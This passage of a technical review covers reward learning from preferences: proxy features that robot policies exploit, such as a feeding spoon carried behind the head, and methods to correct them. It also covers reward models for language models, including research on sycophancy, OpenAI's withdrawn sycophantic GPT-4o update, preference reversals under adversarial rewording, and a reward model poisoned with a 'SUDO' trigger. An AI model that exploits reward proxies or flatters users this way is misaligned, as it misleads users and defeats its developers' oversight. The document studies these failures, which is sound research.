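The learned reward scored the bad policy above the good one in all three tasks, so better policy training wouldn't have helped. In HalfCheetah, by contrast, where a two-legged robot has to run, the reward learned from the largest dataset gave the good policy 816 points and the policy trained on that reward only 191. The reward was roughly right, and the problem was in policy training. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the HalfCheetah reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed.

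The 52,326 preferences are less varied than their number suggests, because the program compared every pair of 324 runs without error, which amounts to a single ranking. The bad runs were bad because the expert had acted partly at random, and random actions rarely add up to the sustained, purposeful mistakes that a policy makes when it optimises a flawed reward. However, recordings of partly trained policies gave no better results.

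More preference data raised success in Feeding, from 6% with 780 preferences to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326, but success in Itch Scratching never rose above about 1%. Tien and colleagues chose tasks in which misidentification occurs, so their results show that it can happen with plentiful, error-free labels, but not how often it does.

### The spoon behind the head

In Feeding, the true reward falls with the spoon's distance from the mouth. The learned reward instead rose with the signed difference between their positions along one axis. The two agree as long as the spoon stays in front of the face, as it did in most of the training runs. With positions in centimetres and the rest of the reward left out, they compare like this:

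| Position of the spoon | Minus the distance | Signed difference |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front of the mouth | −20 | −20 |
| 5 cm in front | −5 | −5 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | −20 | +20 |

Nothing in the first three rows favours one column over the other. But a policy that maximises the signed difference should carry the spoon past the mouth and behind the head, and the robot learned to do this. To see what the network rewarded, the researchers measured how its output changed with each input. The response to the position feature should have switched sign at the mouth, but it stayed positive throughout.

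Unlike the doorbell, the spoon's position relative to the mouth matters to the task. The network has learned the wrong function of that feature, so deleting irrelevant features would not correct the mistake.

In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast. Joint speed was slightly correlated with the true reward in the training data, so the network had learned a small bonus for speed. Such a bonus can become very large at speeds outside the training data. Suppose it is 0.01 per unit of speed. A difference of 5 units between runs then changes their relative score by 0.05, which hardly affects any prediction, but a speed of 1,000 adds 10 to the score. The same network correctly ranked a run in which the arm folded without spinning below a run that reached the target.

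### What made the problem worse

Removing irrelevant features from the input greatly improved the policies in Reacher, where performance fell almost linearly as the number of such features rose. Removing them didn't help in Feeding, which is expected given the spoon example.

Enlarging the reward network steadily improved performance only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In Reacher, performance rose at first and then fell below that of the smallest network, and with small datasets larger networks reduced performance.

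Tien and colleagues also simulated four kinds of imperfect judge: one that errs as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, one that gives less weight to earlier steps, one that skips pairs in which both runs are poor, and one that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Policies got much worse while the reward models' accuracy on held-out preferences stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from less data. The Bradley-Terry judge got only about 3% of the labels wrong, and such errors are informative in theory, but adding more of its labels seemed to do harm.

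The EPIC distance measures how far a learned reward is from the true reward, ignoring differences in shaping and scale, so a smaller distance is better. To find where the errors occur, Tien and colleagues measured it separately on the states in the preference data and on the states the policy visited during its own training.

| Reward model | In the preference data | During policy training |
|---|---|---|
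| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Labels without errors | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Labels with Bradley-Terry errors | 0.136 | 0.164 |

In both comparisons, the model that looked better on the preference data was worse in the states the policy later visited. The differences for label errors are small and come from three training runs, so the reversal there is only suggestive.

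Hiding a relevant feature had the clearest effect. When the reward network had no information about what happened to the food, success in Feeding fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of runs without observing the food, so the failure came from the learned reward and not from the robot's lack of information. The 97% is well above the 60% in the main test, probably because the reward network was larger, so the failure in Feeding also depends on the learning setup.

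In the Itch Scratching task, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. More data, a larger network, error-free labels and the removal of irrelevant features all failed to produce a policy that scratched. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added an input that indicated whether a scratch had just occurred. They suspect that networks more easily learn to use a few features that vary with success throughout a run than a combination of features that matters only at certain moments.

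### Different comparisons rather than more

Better coverage in the data might separate the proxy from the goal, and one comparison of a delivery without a ring against a ring without a delivery would be a good start. More comparisons from the same source may not help. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, study the problem for language models, where proxies include the length of a reply, but their argument applies to any score that is a weighted sum of features. Such a score can rely on a proxy because preferred options have more of it on average, or because differences in the proxy correlate with differences in what matters. Both patterns are properties of the source, so a larger sample from it does not remove them.

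More preference data can, in some cases, stop a learned reward from relying on a proxy. If people choose exactly by the Bradley-Terry formula, their scores are a weighted sum of the relevant features, and the proxy isn't perfectly predictable from those features, the proxy's learned weight will approach zero as the data grows without limit. If the proxy is perfectly predictable from those features, or the formula doesn't fit people's choices, the weight may not approach zero.

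Moya and colleagues recommend adding ties, pairs of options that are equally good but differ in the proxy. Each option counts as the winner half the time. If the model's scores for the two differ by $m$, the loss is

$$-\tfrac12\bigl[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\bigr],\qquad \sigma(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},$$

which is smallest at $m=0$. Two segments without a delivery, one with a ring and one without, would thus push the weight on the bell towards zero. But someone has to suspect the bell before they can make this pair. In Feeding, they would have to think of pairing a spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth with one 10 cm behind it.

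### Letting the policy reveal the proxy

Even if nobody can guess the proxy in advance, people can discover it by watching the policy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) recommends collecting feedback while the policy learns, so that people can correct the reward when they see the policy exploit a loophole. Christiano and colleagues drew the same lesson from the Pong agents that prolonged volleys without scoring.

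Tien and colleagues repeatedly took ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the original runs, and updated the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, the policies still performed poorly, even though the reward's accuracy remained very high. They call the experiment preliminary, and a different schedule might have worked better. They also tried to keep the policy close to the original data by adding a penalty from a second network trained to recognise unfamiliar states. This made performance even worse, because the policy learned to exploit the second network as well.

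Feedback during training can also produce a good policy without a good reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze rewards learned this way and used them to train new policies from scratch. In HalfCheetah, training the original policy for longer between rounds of comparisons, with the number of comparisons fixed, improved that policy but made the new policies worse. This is probably because a policy that improves quickly produces mostly good segments to compare, so the reward model learns little about the poor behaviour from which every new policy starts.

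The researchers found a clearer case in a small world with two rooms, where the agent should stay in the inner one. The original policies rarely visited the outer room, so the data hardly constrained the learned reward there, and single reward networks sometimes gave it high values by accident. Some of the new policies pursued these values and earned almost no true reward. When the researchers averaged five networks, the accidental errors partly cancelled, and every new policy did at least as well as the original. Averaging can't remove a proxy that all five networks share, such as the doorbell.

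McKinney and colleagues acknowledge that someone who only wants the original policy can keep it and discard the learned reward. The reward matters when an engineer wants to train a different robot, or to continue training after people have stopped giving feedback.

### Choosing what to compare in fixed recordings

When it is too risky to run a partly trained policy, a reward function may have to be learned from recordings alone. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six small grid tasks for this situation. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. An agent that walks straight to the goal and stops there always ends with calm water, so the reward function may learn to reward calm water. In the other three, a cue such as the goal's location or a key's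 colour is reliable in 90% of the training settings but not in the test. To imitate situations where failures have serious consequences, the paper limits poor runs to 10% of the recordings.

IMPEC builds a ranking of runs. It picks the run whose place in the ranking should reduce the model's uncertainty the most, and a judge compares that run with a few already in the ranking. The other comparisons follow by transitivity. Placing a new run among 20 others takes about five judgments and yields 20 comparisons.

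| Task | Standard method, average return | IMPEC, average return | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.9 | 18.1 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.2 | 11.8 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.7 | 17.7 | 0.08 |
| Lava, goal moved | 3.5 | 7.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key | 10.6 | 11.5 | 0.26 |
| Go to a door | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.37 |

Both methods used the same number of questions. The gains are large in four tasks, but with five training runs per task, only one of these gains is statistically convincing. In a further test with 25 training runs, IMPEC's policy failed twice and the standard method's failed six times. The standard method became as consistent as IMPEC when it had ten times as many comparisons. This supports the coverage reply, since the recordings contained the distinction and enough questions revealed it. Two existing methods that choose informative pairs without building a ranking were often no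 better than random choice.

IMPEC relies on the judge rarely making errors, because one wrong answer can misplace a run and corrupt every comparison inferred from its position. Chen and colleagues kept errors low and acknowledge this limit. The method also relies on some recorded run separating the proxy from the goal. If no agent ever stops away from the goal, no choice of comparisons can show that calm water is worthless.

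### Asking people for their reasons

A person who prefers one segment can also say why. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) use such reasons in a method called ReCouPLe, described in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. They tested it with a robot arm that should always handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red when the task was to pick it up and always blue when the task was to place it in a bin, so colour predicted size perfectly within each task. They swapped the colours for the test.

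ReCouPLe works as follows:

1. A network turns a segment into a vector $\phi$. A language model turns the task description into a vector $\theta$ and the reason, "the cube is larger", into a vector $\psi$. The segment's reward is $\phi\cdot\theta$.
2. The program splits $\phi$ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_\parallel=\frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_\perp=\phi-\phi_\parallel.$$

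3. It trains the network to predict the preference from $\phi_\parallel\cdot\theta$ alone, and penalises any difference between the two segments in $\phi_\perp\cdot\theta$. A further term stops the first part from taking over the whole reward.

The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly after the colour swap. With the original colours, every method scored at least 94%.

| Training | Pick up | Place in bin |
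|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 54 | 83 |
| Both tasks, no reasons | 60 | 82 |
| Both tasks, reasons as an additional label | 62 | 80 |
| Both tasks, ReCouPLe | 82 | 94 |

When the network's input was camera images instead of a list of measurements, the standard method's accuracy for picking up fell to 17% because it relied on colour. ReCouPLe reached 71% with two tasks and 96% with four. With measurements as input and reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, ReCouPLe reached 78%. Doubling the comparisons to 2,000 per task raised its accuracy from 82% to 91%, while training on both tasks without reasons reached only 69%.

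This improvement depends on the two tasks sharing the reason "the cube is larger" but having opposite colours, so that a single direction $\psi$ for redness would get one of them wrong. If red cubes were larger in every task, the network, which learns $\phi$ from scratch, could satisfy all the losses by making $\psi$ stand for redness. Training on both tasks without reasons lacks this constraint, because each task has its own vector $\theta$ and can use colour differently. Hwang and colleagues' test with background colours also reversed the colours between tasks. ReCouPLe should therefore help less when a proxy accompanies the goal in the same way in every task.

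The method also assumes that the reasons are true. A program supplied them here, but Hwang and colleagues note that people's reasons may be wrong, incomplete or costly to collect. A looser version of the method, which suits judges with many different reasons, reached only 63% for picking up.

### Correcting a hand-written reward

The remaining reply is to start from a hand-written reward and use preferences only to correct its mistakes. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call this preference-based reward repair (PBRR). The new reward is the hand-written one plus a learned correction $g(s,a,s')$. In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the current reward and compares the policy's runs with those of a reference policy, such as one trained to imitate a few human drivers.

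When the hand-written reward ranks a pair of runs wrongly, either raising the preferred run's score or lowering the other's can fix the ranking. Hand-written rewards often err by giving too much for something, so PBRR favours lowering the other run's score by penalising corrections to the preferred run. For pairs that the hand-written reward already ranks correctly, it penalises any correction. Both penalties fade as comparisons accumulate.

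The tests covered pandemic restrictions, insulin doses, motorway traffic and a grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. The written rewards led to badly wrong behaviour. In the traffic task, for example, the reward was average speed, and the controlled cars blocked a slip road so that nobody else could join the motorway. After the first round of preferences, no alternative method did better than PBRR in any task. PBRR's advantage was statistically significant in at least one round in every task except traffic. Each round took between 361 and 6,241 simulated preferences on complete or very long runs, which would be a lot of work for people.

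In the tomato world, a reward learned from scratch settled on a proxy. Runs that visited more tomatoes were always better, so after 1,800 preferences the learned reward favored being on a tomato square, and the robot stayed on one. The true reward counts only the first visit. The written reward had a different flaw, because a sprinkler square made all the tomatoes look watered. Another method learned a correction to the written reward using only comparisons among its own policy's runs. The policy kept heading for the sprinkler, and the method came to overvalue the tomatoes on the way there, because its comparisons lacked the contrast that runs from the reference policy provide.

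PBRR relies on the written reward being mostly right. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give an example in which it can miss the best of four options. The written reward favours the first option, and the reference policy always picks the third. One comparison shows that the first is worse than the third, so PBRR lowers the first option's score and the learned policy moves to the fourth. If the fourth beats the third, as the written reward predicts, nothing more changes, even if the second is the best. Assuming that preferences are based on regret and free of errors, and that every possible pair of runs is compared, the researchers prove that a policy that has stopped changing is at least as good as the reference policy, which is a weak guarantee if the reference policy is poor.

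The repaired rewards also worked reliably when the researchers repeated the policy training with different random seeds. But this was an easier test than McKinney and colleagues' training from scratch, because each policy started as a copy of the reference policy, except in the tomato world. Longer training on the repaired reward did no harm in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but performance eventually declined in the insulin task.

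## Proxies in the reward models of language models

If a language model's reward model gives higher scores to long replies, bold headings, a confident tone or agreement with the user, the policy can produce these in every reply with almost no difficulty, whereas a robot that has learned a reward for the doorbell still has to get to the door.

The labels are also harder to interpret. Two replies to the same question usually differ in accuracy, length, layout and tone, but the reward model gives each reply a single score. People may also like some features that nobody wants to reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites a finding by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues that people tend to prefer replies that match the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. Unlike the doorbell, agreement therefore affects the choices themselves.

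Length is harder to classify as a proxy, since a longer answer may be better because it covers more. The direction of the bias also depends on the task. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* that existing reward models gave lower scores to longer solutions in mathematics.

### How training amplifies a small bias

Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false. Shapira and colleagues ask when training on a learned reward makes it more common. They start from the usual objective for chatbots, which rewards a high score but penalises the policy for moving away from the base model it started from. The best policy under this objective is

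$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply and $r$ the learned reward. The number $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure, and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Now take a prompt that contains a false belief. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base model's agreeing replies, and $m_0$ the average over its correcting replies. Then

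$$\text{odds of agreeing after training}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{m_1}{m_0}.$$

Agreement becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

Suppose that raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one 55% of the time, and that their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The learned reward then gives agreeing replies a lead of $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. If all agreeing replies have one score and all correcting replies another, the rate of agreement changes as follows:

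| Agreement before training | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=5$ | $\beta=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 20% | 23% | 41% | 65% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 7% |

A model that agrees in 50% of its replies before training agrees in 88% afterwards, although the raters favoured agreement only slightly. This happens with a reward model that fits the raters' choices perfectly and would be accurate and well calibrated on new pairs. The bottom row shows that a base model that assigns high probability to the correct facts is safer, because it produces few agreeing replies for training to promote.

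The averages $m_1$ and $m_0$ depend heavily on the highest scores, so strong and weak training can have opposite effects. Suppose every correcting reply scores 0.5, while 95% of agreeing replies score 0 and the other 5% score 2. Agreeing replies score lower on average, at 0.1. If the model initially agrees 50% of the time, training with $\beta=1$ lowers agreement to 44%, but $\beta=5$ raises it to 99%, because nearly all replies are then agreeing ones that score 2.

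Under weak pressure, only the average rewards matter. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the Bradley-Terry model fits, agreeing replies have the higher average reward exactly when the raters' average log-odds of preferring agreement are positive. This average is over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting reply. Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons even when this average is negative. If agreeing replies win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but 1% of the time in the tenth, they win 54% of comparisons overall, yet the average log-odds are slightly negative.

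The researchers tested how often real reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction of it. They added a user's mistaken opinion to factual questions, generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it for each prompt, and scored the replies with public reward models. The endorsing replies had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then used a reward model to pick the best of $N$ replies from an ordinary chatbot. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where endorsing replies had the higher average score and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

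These experiments test what happens once a reward leans towards agreement, but not whether biased labels caused the lean, since the researchers did not measure or vary the labels. A version of the chatbot trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than the version before it, which is a little surprising because the reward leaned towards correction on most prompts. Strong leans towards agreement on a minority of prompts might outweigh weak leans towards correction on many others.

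Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because raters who share the misconception will favour replies that repeat it. They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. It penalises agreement with a false belief by $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(m_1/m_0)$ whenever this number is positive. In the 55% example the penalty is 0.2, which equals the lead that the raters' bias created. But the correction requires a program that detects agreement, and the policy may learn to evade it, for instance by endorsing a belief through selective framing. The penalty also doesn't reduce sycophancy below the base model's level.

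They suggest that their analysis supports replacing human raters with written rules or AI feedback, but that may not be enough. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a reward to the preferences of Gemma, a Google language model that judged replies by the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted reward gave it a positive weight. Unlike an ordinary reward model, this reward is a weighted sum of named behaviours, so the researchers could see the problem and penalise sycophancy directly, or forbid positive weights on undesirable behaviours.

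### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

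The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable replies. For example, if the primary signal subtracts 1 point for flattery and the ratings add 2, flattery increases the combined reward once the ratings have more than a third of the total weight.

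OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the sycophantic version of GPT‑4o. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and chose to trust the users' response. That response was unlikely to expose the problem, because it measured much the same approval as the new reward signal. OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

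The episode fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, since the users who give thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also wrote the prompts. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that removes only the rating signal, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

### Edits that reverse a preference

A reward model that relied only on what people care about would keep its preference when someone rewords the replies. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests this with pairs of replies that the model initially ranks correctly. In one test, GPT-4o takes up to 15 rounds to rewrite the words that most affect the two scores, while trying to keep their meaning. In the other, the researchers add a warning such as "This response may be harmful or misleading" to the better reply and an endorsement to the worse one, trying up to five pairs of phrases.

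The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly before any edit, and the percentage of those whose ranking the edits reversed. The safety pairs come from a human-labelled dataset. Each truthfulness pair contains a reference answer and a false answer from a language model.

| Reward model | Safety: correct at first | Reversed by rewording | Reversed by added phrases | Truthfulness: correct at first | Reversed by rewording | Reversed by added phrases |
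|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 61.9 | 41.0 | 36.0 | 28.4 | 63.1 | 85.0 |
| Skywork, 4 billion | 63.8 | 37.8 | 33.1 | 28.4 | 64.1 | 71.9 |
| Beaver, 7 billion | 53.0 | 53.2 | 76.0 | 14.4 | 60.0 | 99.4 |
| Poisoned, 7 billion | 73.9 | 30.7 | 26.6 | 63.6 | 27.7 | 23.9 |

Other researchers had trained the poisoned model to reverse its preferences when the prompt contains "SUDO". It reversed them in 92.5% of the safety pairs and 96.9% of the truthfulness pairs.

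These rates come from an attack that uses the model's own gradients to guide the rewording and stops as soon as the preference flips, so random paraphrases would presumably flip far fewer. The edits also may not preserve what a rater would care about. In one example, a reply to someone who drinks to feel better originally describes alcohol as "something you use to calm down", and the edited version calls it "your go-to for unwinding", which is a breezier tone for a sensitive subject. A reader might also reasonably mark down a reply that describes itself as harmful. On the truthfulness pairs, three of the four models mostly scored the false answer higher before any edits, so the high reversal rates there apply to a minority of pairs.

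An attack is still a relevant test, because policy training is also a search for whatever raises the score. The researchers also trained a small correction on features extracted from the reward model's internal state. On the safety pairs, the correction restored the larger Skywork model's right preference in 81% of pairs reversed by added phrases, and in 69% when the phrases were of a kind it had not been trained on. It restored only 21% of pairs reversed by rewording.

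### Separating wanted features inside the model

CausalRM, Yang and colleagues' method, tries to keep proxies out of the reward without anyone having to name them. A language model turns the prompt and reply into a vector $h$. CausalRM splits this into two smaller vectors, $z^c$ for "causal" features and $z^{nc}$ for the rest, and computes the reward from $z^c$ alone. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{pref}}(z^c)+\lambda_1K(z^c)+\lambda_2\bigl\lVert h-\hat h(z^c,z^{nc})\bigr\rVert^2+\lambda_3K(z^{nc})-\lambda_4L_{\text{adv}}(z^{nc}).$$

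$L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual preference loss. The terms $K$ penalise the amount of information in each vector, and the squared term penalises error in reconstructing $h$ from the two together. In the last term, $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss of an adversary, a small network that learns to predict the preference from $z^{nc}$. Because of the minus sign, the rest of the model learns to increase this loss.

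The method identifies wanted features only by whether they help predict the labels, without any explicit reference to length or agreement. It therefore assumes that proxies don't predict the labels, or add so little that the information penalty removes them. If raters consistently favour agreement, the method would treat sycophancy as a cause of quality, because agreement predicts the labels, the adversary removes it from $z^{nc}$, and the reconstruction term moves it into $z^c$.

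Its results are better than this suggests. In one test, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred replies and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. If they added it to each reply independently, the preferred reply is the one with the phrase in 94% of the pairs where only one reply has it. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected replies. The last column of the table shows how much accuracy each reward model lost. The other columns cover mathematics datasets that differ from the training data.

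| Reward model | Accuracy on preferences, mathematics | Correct answers by the trained policy | Change in accuracy from the added phrase, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.0 | 83.1 | −11.4 |
| GoalRM | 82.2 | 88.5 | −8.9 |
| InfoRM | 82.5 | 49.9 | −4.0 |
| CausalRM | 85.6 | 89.6 | −1.7 |

CausalRM is best in every column. But InfoRM, an earlier method that CausalRM extends, already limits the information that reaches the reward and achieves most of the improvement in the last column. So the information limit probably matters more than the adversary for this phrase.

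InfoRM predicted preferences about as well as the standard model and resisted the added phrase much better, yet training on it cut the policy's accuracy on these mathematics problems from 80.0% to 49.9%. During training, InfoRM's predicted reward diverged from the policy's true accuracy, while CausalRM's predicted reward and its policy's accuracy kept moving together. A reward model's resistance to a planted proxy in dialogue is evidently a poor guide to which proxies a policy will find in mathematics.

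### Changing one attribute at a time

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, change the data instead. Their method, Crome, has a language model list the attributes that ought to decide quality, such as factual accuracy, and then produces two kinds of new pairs:

- The language model rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse and leaves the rest alone as far as possible. The better version counts as preferred.
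- The program attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so the pair counts as a tie.

The tied pairs use the same loss as Moya and colleagues' ties, but they don't require anyone to suspect a particular proxy. If making an answer clearer also makes it longer, training on the rewritten pair rewards both clarity and length. When the same two answers are placed under an unrelated question, the clarity is useless but the difference in length remains, so training on the tie teaches the model not to reward length alone.

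The method assumes that the language model's list contains what people want, and that the model's edits change little else. A theorem supports the method under idealised conditions, where the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of proxies. One condition is that changing the wanted attributes doesn't change the proxies, which the clarity example violates. The ties may not fully correct for this. For example, a reward equal to relevance multiplied by length satisfies every tie, because it gives both answers 0 under an unrelated question, but it still increases with length whenever the answer is on topic.

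On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, Crome raised the accuracy of a Bradley-Terry model with 9 billion parameters from 79.1% to 85.5%. RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs, reached 83.5% and beat Crome on difficult chat questions, 69.2% to 65.8%. Crome's largest gain was in safety, where it scored 84.1% and RRM scored 73.1%. When the researchers reworded the test items or added irrelevant text, a version of Crome that compares two answers directly lost 19.8% of its accuracy and the same version of RRM lost 21.5%, so Crome's higher accuracy on altered text comes largely from its higher accuracy on the original text.

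The researchers also had each reward model pick the best of $N$ answers, and GPT-4 compared the picks. Leaving out ties, Crome's pick beat the standard model's about two-thirds of the time, whether $N$ was 4 or 32, so its advantage didn't shrink as selection became stricter. But picking from 32 ordinary answers puts only mild pressure on a reward model, since a trained policy can learn to write answers that the original model would almost never produce.

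### Guarantees and their conditions

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a program can recover the wanted features under either of two sets of conditions.

If someone can record the proxy, for example as the length of each reply, the method defines the wanted features as those that are statistically independent of it. The proof requires every other feature to change visibly with the proxy. This definition is convenient, but if complete answers tend to be longer, completeness isn't independent of length, and the method discards it along with the padding.

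If nobody knows the proxy, the method compares different raters. If each rater's reward is a weighted sum of some set of features, and the replies and raters vary enough, the method can recover the features that all raters share. These are the wanted features, provided that every rater cares about every wanted feature and no proxy influences all raters. The method would treat agreeing with the rater as a wanted feature if all raters liked it, and would drop an important quality if even one rater ignored it. The condition on shared proxies is probably harder to meet, because the best-known proxies influence many people.

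Ng and colleagues tested only the known proxy in their experiments with text. In one, the phrase "Yes, you are right." accompanied correct answers in training more often than in testing. In the other, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The table gives accuracy at the worst of several levels of mismatch between training and test data.

| Reward model | Agreement phrase | Colour and size |
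|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues' method, CARD | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Standard | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Random | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The standard model did worse than chance on the reviews because it had learned the proxy. CARD avoided this, but its accuracy of 0.60 is still weak for telling positive reviews from negative ones. A reward trained on all of CARD's features, including the proxies, reached 0.55, so most of the gain in accuracy came from the new representation rather than from removing the proxy. Removing the proxy did reduce a separate measure of bias from 0.42 to 0.15. The experiments did not include training a policy.

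### When a policy optimises the corrected reward

Other corrections also start from a known proxy. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts neurons associated with five proxies: length, paragraphs, overlap, exclamation marks and bold text. Even if such a correction removes the bias from a test set, the bias may remain where it affects the policy.

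*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) shows this for length. One common correction fits a curve of reward against length over all replies and subtracts that curve from the reward. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, this cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But training and best-of-$N$ selection compare replies to the same prompt. Among those replies, the correlation became stronger for three of the four reward models, and the corrected rewards favoured shorter replies. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same-prompt correlation became stronger for all four models, and the corrected rewards favoured longer replies.

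Correcting scores for length can create a bias. Suppose replies to an easy prompt have 100 and 120 words and both score 1, while replies to a harder prompt have 300 and 320 words and both score 2. Length makes no difference within either prompt, but across all four replies the score rises by about 0.005 per word. Subtracting this trend removes the overall correlation but puts the longer reply to each prompt about 0.1 points below the shorter one.

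*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) examines how correcting a reward for length bias affects policy training. The reward comes from a frozen critic, a network that scores complete answers to problems with checkable solutions, so the bias does not come from human raters. Without a correction, the policy's answers became 35.2% shorter. With increasingly strong corrections, their length changed by −4.2%, +12.8% and +33.6%. The strongest correction had weakened the correlation between score and length among correct answers from −0.58 to −0.26, but shifted it from −0.32 to +0.22 among incorrect ones, so the policy could still exploit length. Yet that policy reached a peak score of 29.2, compared with 25.0 for a policy trained with full supervision. Evidently, a correction can improve a policy's answers even when the policy still exploits length, by making answers longer instead of shorter.

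## The view that human labels omit what the evaluator did not notice

A rater can easily see which of two replies is longer, but may need effort to find a false claim in one of them. If most raters miss the claim, their choices between that reply and an accurate one split almost evenly, and the Bradley-Terry model gives the two replies almost the same score. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that an even split can occur because the options are close in value or because the difference between them is large but hard to see. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward. Xing thinks the hidden differences matter most for safety, since they include fluent but subtly misleading replies and plans whose harm comes late.

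### Attention as a multiplier

Let $\Delta$ be the true difference in value between two options, by the judgement a person would reach after taking in everything relevant. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing the first option are

$$\ell=\eta+\beta\,\Delta.$$

The multiplier $\beta\ge 0$ is evaluator attention, meaning how closely the judge examines the difference (unrelated to attention weights in a transformer). The default $\eta$ is a tendency to choose one option for reasons other than its value, such as its position on the screen. If there is no default and attention is the same for every pair, the Bradley-Terry model holds with all rewards multiplied by $\beta$, which does not change which policies are best. If attention varies between pairs, the policies that look best under the learned reward can change.

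Suppose people choose the first option 55% of the time, so the log-odds are 0.2. Here are three explanations that fit equally well:

| Explanation | Default | Attention | True difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The options are close in value | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| The first is much better, but few people see why | 0 | 0.05 | 4 |
| The first is worse, but its layout appeals | 1.2 | 0.5 | −2 |

The model's motive comes from rational inattention, an economic theory that Christopher Sims developed, in which people gather information only as far as it repays the effort. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, apply it to choices such as hiring, where a firm decides how long to interview each candidate and what to ask. They assume that the cost of information is proportional to the uncertainty it removes, and prove that the best strategy chooses option $i$ with probability

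$$P_i=\frac{e^{(v_i+\alpha_i)/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{(v_j+\alpha_j)/\lambda}},$$

where $v_i$ is the option's true payoff, $\alpha_i$ reflects what the person believed beforehand, and $\lambda$ is the unit cost of information. As information gets more expensive, choices depend less on the true payoffs and more on prior beliefs. With two options, the log-odds have the same form as Xing's, with attention equal to $1/\lambda$ and prior beliefs supplying the default.

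Xing calls the model "motivated by rather than derived from" this theory. The theorem gives the choice probability for one state of the evidence, not the average over all the evidence a rater might face. Xing's default also covers effects of order and layout that the theory leaves out. Finally, the theory is about what is worth noticing for the person choosing, and a paid rater may lose nothing by missing an error that matters a great deal to users.

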